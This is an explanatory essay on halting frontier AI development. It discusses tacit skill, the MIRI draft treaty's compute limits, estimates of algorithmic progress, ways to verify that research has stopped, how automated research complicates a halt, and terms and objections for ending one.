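The laser builders Collins studied failed when they had only articles to follow, and Inflection's decline suggests that AI may have a similar problem. Running a very large training job takes judgement about when to stop it, which settings to change and whether a strange result comes from the data, the code or a broken machine. When Meta trained a large language model in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced its staff to restart the job by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Few people have done this work at the largest scale, and experience with small models may not be a good substitute because some methods behave differently on large ones.

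But much AI knowledge is already in a form a machine can run. A drawing of a laser leaves out details that the builder has to supply, whereas a training program contains every setting it needs to run. An AI team that copied the whole program and its data would copy even the details whose importance nobody had noticed, like the impurity in Fogbank. Copying helps less if the new team has different chips or has lost part of the data.

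AI researchers also get faster feedback than weapon designers did. They can run a small experiment in a day, so a new team can learn by trial and error at modest cost. Meta published the log of its training run, which shows that developers can write down some of the judgement used in training a model. The short lag between open-weight models and the frontier is further evidence against a large role for tacit skill, because several companies have come close to the frontier without using the leaders' code, as far as the public record shows. But these companies had experienced staff and had never stopped practising.

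Tacit skill therefore probably matters less for repeating a known result than for going beyond it. A new team with good code and enough chips would probably succeed but waste time and computing power on mistakes that an experienced team would avoid. AI systems that do some of the research might reduce that waste. During a long halt, most former staff could maintain their general skills by doing ordinary software work. But they could practise running a training job on 100,000 chips only if they had that many chips, so a halt that took the chips away would also gradually weaken that skill, at a rate nobody has measured.

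## Proposals to halt frontier AI and to verify that research has stopped

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks at most, and the company decided when to restart. Some researchers want governments to impose a much longer halt, perhaps for decades, and to check that nobody breaks it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California wrote a complete draft treaty, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction, and they want to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely.

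Governments are a long way from adopting such a proposal. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. A year later, Finke wrote in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that work towards an agreement was still at a very early stage. He reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible.

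### Limits on chips and on research

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The limits on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only listed techniques |
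| Less than 10^22 | Needs no approval |
| Further training of a model made before the agreement, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban would start below the scale developers had already reached. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Within 120 days, each member would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

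The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips and into training methods that would undermine verification. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

Scher and colleagues think each set of limits would fail without the other. If governments restricted only research, companies could still get better models by using more chips. If governments restricted only chips, better methods would reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. At an improvement of threefold a year, the estimate they use, a result that takes 10^24 operations at the start of the halt would need a third as many each year:

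| Years after the halt begins | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

After a little more than four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could match one that had been at the limit of the ban. Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That reduction equals nearly two years of average progress.

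The threefold rate may be too high for anyone restricted to small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* starts from an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but can account for less than a hundredfold improvement in small models. That is at most about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate the hundredfold saving would take 11 years instead of four. The experiments used models far smaller than a run of 10^22 operations could produce, so the rate under the draft's limits would probably be between 1.5-fold and threefold a year. Limits on chips alone might therefore remain effective for longer than Scher and colleagues assume, but probably not for the decades they want.

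### The models, methods and people that would remain

The draft would leave a large residual capability, mostly on purpose. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 operations each, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using the published models. The limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from substantially improving old models.

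Published methods would remain too. Members could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise help with prohibited research, but the draft has no provision for recalling papers that people have already read. For training runs above 10^22 operations, inspectors would compare the code with a list of approved techniques. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. As with environmental sampling in Iraq, inspectors would look for traces of the work and would not need to know who did it.

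Each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. The technical body could interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they work now and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow science centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent for monitoring employment and offering incentives. The precedent is mixed because the grants may also have helped weapons institutes survive.

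AI companies could also lawfully keep many of their teams together. They could go on selling access to existing models, which requires engineers who know the models and can run large data centres. With those engineers still in place, the companies could restart development quickly. Scher and colleagues discuss the danger of a quick restart mainly in terms of chips. They note that if governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against proposing dismantlement because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can track the chips.

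### How much computing power new methods need

Limits on chips would help stop research if researchers needed many chips to invent better methods. To test whether they do, Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, listed 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). For each one, he added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the power of the hardware.

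A cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a cap on total computation at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Nine of the 36 used almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and did not require training a whole model, although some needed a lot of hardware for short tests. The experiments in the original transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight older chips and used about 4 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/250 of the level at which the draft treaty would require approval.

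Barnett concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow the improvement of AI methods dramatically. His figures omit failed experiments, earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. He also could not include unpublished methods from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and these methods may have needed more hardware. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully, so some innovations that used more computing power than a cap would allow might still have been possible under it.

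A method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that AI developers say this happens to many ideas, so they need larger tests to find the good ones. The size of a method's benefit can also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that transformers needed about an eighth as much computing power as the older networks they replaced to reach an easy target, and about a 29th as much to reach a harder one. A researcher with a few chips could have invented the transformer but would have had trouble telling how valuable it was.

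The hardware used to develop new methods has also roughly doubled each year in Barnett's data. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, far more than the draft would leave unmonitored. Researchers may have used more chips because they had more, so the trend does not show that they will need more. Under a halt on chips, small groups could probably still produce ideas but not find out which ones work at the frontier.

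### Checking that people have stopped

Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI at perhaps tens of thousands, but the figure depends heavily on who is counted. The draft treaty's commentary counts 2,708 contributors named in the announcements or technical reports of six leading models, and estimates about 5,000 technical staff after allowing for companies that publish no such list. It also quotes an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Tens of millions of people know the basics. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people, but not of everyone who might learn the skills during a long halt.

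Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify limits on research. Five of them, including education for researchers and statements by political leaders, would make violations less likely but are not verification in the usual sense.

| Purpose | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, records that inspectors can request |
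| Checking what declared chips are doing | 5 | Reviews of training code for new methods |
| Preventing spread | 3 | Keeping algorithms, data and research-capable AI systems secure |

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. A whistleblower can reveal a project that inspectors did not know to look for and explain its purpose, which satellite images cannot show. His model is an American scheme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty adds asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

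The chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting it:

chance that somebody reports = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the project, an invented figure, a project of 300 people would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure and one of ten people about 10 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the risk to a state project, because managers would choose loyal staff and the staff would share the same fears. The absence of leaks is therefore fairly good evidence that an open country has no large project, but weak evidence that a police state has no small one.

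Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and large data centres. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only conspicuous inputs and it can need relatively few chips. According to the draft treaty's commentary, agencies should find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but it is uncertain whether they would find those with 1,000, and clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Intelligence could therefore give good assurance that nobody is secretly training a very large model, but much less assurance that nobody is testing new methods.

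Interviews are cheap and have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft would let the researcher's own government oversee them to prevent mistreatment, which could make researchers as guarded as the scientists in Iraq were. As in Iraq, interviews would be useful mainly for claims inspectors could check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, but found that most of the other methods they studied still needed years of development.

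Automated code review would apply to declared organisations, such as the AI companies that exist today. An AI system would read their code and experiment logs and alert inspectors only when it found signs of banned research, so the companies would not have to show all their secrets to foreigners. The review could cover far more code than human auditors could read. A clean result would be evidence that a company's declaration was correct, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the company had submitted everything, that the reviewing system was competent, and that nobody had tampered with it.

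Scher expects that if governments made the research a crime, total effort on frontier AI would fall to about 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. If progress in methods slowed in the same proportion, 10 per cent of the effort would produce about a 1.1-fold gain a year instead of threefold, and the hundredfold saving would take about 42 years. But the remaining effort might include a well-funded state project with some of the best researchers, which could achieve much more than its share of the former workforce suggests.

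### When AI systems can do the research

All these estimates assume that people do most of the work. If an AI system can do AI research, its weights contain much of the know-how that a halt is meant to disperse, and anyone who copies the weights has that know-how too. None of it would be lost through retirement, job changes or lack of practice. In the model of forgetting used for shipyards and aircraft factories, the retained share would be 1.00 for as long as somebody kept the file and suitable chips to run it.

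This would weaken several of the checks on people. A project that replaced most of its staff with AI systems would have fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer former employees to interview. Redirection would be pointless for the AI systems, since nobody needs to pay them to stay out of weapons work or AI research. Scher writes that most AI research today needs both human experts and computing power, but that it will need only computing power once AI systems are good enough. Inspectors would have one advantage, in his view, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

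It is hard to judge from outside how far AI companies have automated their research. In mid-2026 Scher said the leading companies were trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers but that people were still important in the process, and expected the balance to shift substantially within several years. The AI agents that found flaws in OpenAI's research environments before its October restart did skilled technical work, but that work was narrower than deciding what to study and judging whether a result matters. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose the tasks, decide what counts as the AI system having done the work, and have an incentive to impress investors.

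Even a system that could do every part of a researcher's job might not speed up research much if it had few chips for experiments. Economists ask whether labour and computing power are substitutes, so that more of one makes up for less of the other, or complements, so that the scarcer one limits progress. The two extremes look like this, with both inputs set to 1 before the halt:

progress if substitutes = (labour + computing power) ÷ 2

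progress if complements = the smaller of labour and computing power

Suppose AI systems increase research labour tenfold while a halt keeps computing power fixed. If labour and computing power are perfect substitutes with equal weight, progress rises to 5.5 times its old rate. If they are perfect complements, progress does not change. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate which case is closer to the truth. It found that the two inputs were strong substitutes in its baseline model, but almost perfect complements in a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. The sample was small, so neither result is firm.

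Automated AI researchers would also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this computing power as a possible separate bottleneck, alongside experiments, training and any parts of the research that still need people. A secret project would have to divide its chips among running the researchers, doing experiments and training models. Controlling chips would therefore still be useful after research was automated, and would matter more because inspectors could no longer rely on experts being scarce.

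The capability that remains after a halt depends on when the halt happens. Scher and colleagues argue for a halt before anyone trains a system that can automate much of AI research, because afterwards inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as stop new training. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to pose this problem. They would need to revisit that judgement before any government signed the draft treaty, since it lets people keep using models that already exist when it takes effect.

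### Ending the halt

A halt that is meant to be temporary gives its members a reason to prepare for its end. Finke examined how a hypothetical agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit the size of training runs might end. None of the earlier treaties he surveyed named specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommended a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice.

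Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to match the members and is starting to build, and the members need to be free to respond before it finishes. This calculation covers buildings and chips but leaves out the time needed to reassemble a team. A company that had kept its staff on existing models might be able to resume frontier work immediately, while one whose researchers had scattered might not.

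Unequal losses during a halt could change which country leads. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose, for illustration, that when a halt ends the American teams have dispersed and need 12 months to regain their old level, while the Chinese teams have stayed together and need only three. If the Chinese teams then progress at the old pace, they reach the former American level after ten months, two months before the Americans do. A government that expected this would want to keep its own teams ready, as the United States tried to do with nuclear testing, and would suspect its rivals of doing the same.

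Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed-term halt to end without renewal could use the remaining time to prepare. They could lawfully hire people, plan data centres and collect data unless the agreement also covered those activities. After inspectors had spent five years confirming that nobody was training large models, several companies might start within weeks of the term ending. If the halt instead ended when safety conditions were met, such as agreement among experts that the main risks are under control, developers would have no certain date to prepare for. But such conditions are harder to verify, and companies would have a strong financial interest in appearing to meet them.

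The draft treaty is stricter. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If the state complied, replacing the chips would take so long that its researchers' skills would hardly affect how soon it could restart. But compliance would be difficult to enforce, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

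### Objections to a halt

**Civil liberties.** The measures include monitoring software on researchers' computers, checks on where they work and review of papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The closest US precedent is a law that makes nuclear weapons design information secret from the moment anyone creates it, and its constitutionality remains unresolved. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because superintelligence could give a handful of people unrivalled power, and that narrow legal powers and international oversight would limit abuse. Their reply is a reason to accept some intrusion, but each measure still needs its own justification. A government could adopt whistleblower protection, which intrudes very little, and reject monitoring software.

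**Enforcement.** The draft lets members request inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours, but the coalition's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand similar inspections, which the inspected state cannot veto on its own, but they have never done so. Scher and colleagues rely partly on national intelligence agencies to compensate for this weakness. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage and military strikes against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, and asks other members not to retaliate. A nuclear-armed state might retaliate anyway. The wars over Iran's nuclear programme also show that attacks can leave inspectors knowing less than before.

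A halt would delay better medicines, cheaper services and any other benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models in use and exempt specialised systems, and they argue that no government would accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from any other technology. The argument is strong for those who accept that figure. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. The majority evidently put it lower, and people who think the risk is far smaller could reasonably prefer a shorter halt or none.

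**Countries that do not sign.** Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They propose denying chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement while allowing members to trade chips under supervision. This could work for some time because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. It would do little about published methods and open-weight models, which countries outside the agreement could keep using and improving with the chips they already had.
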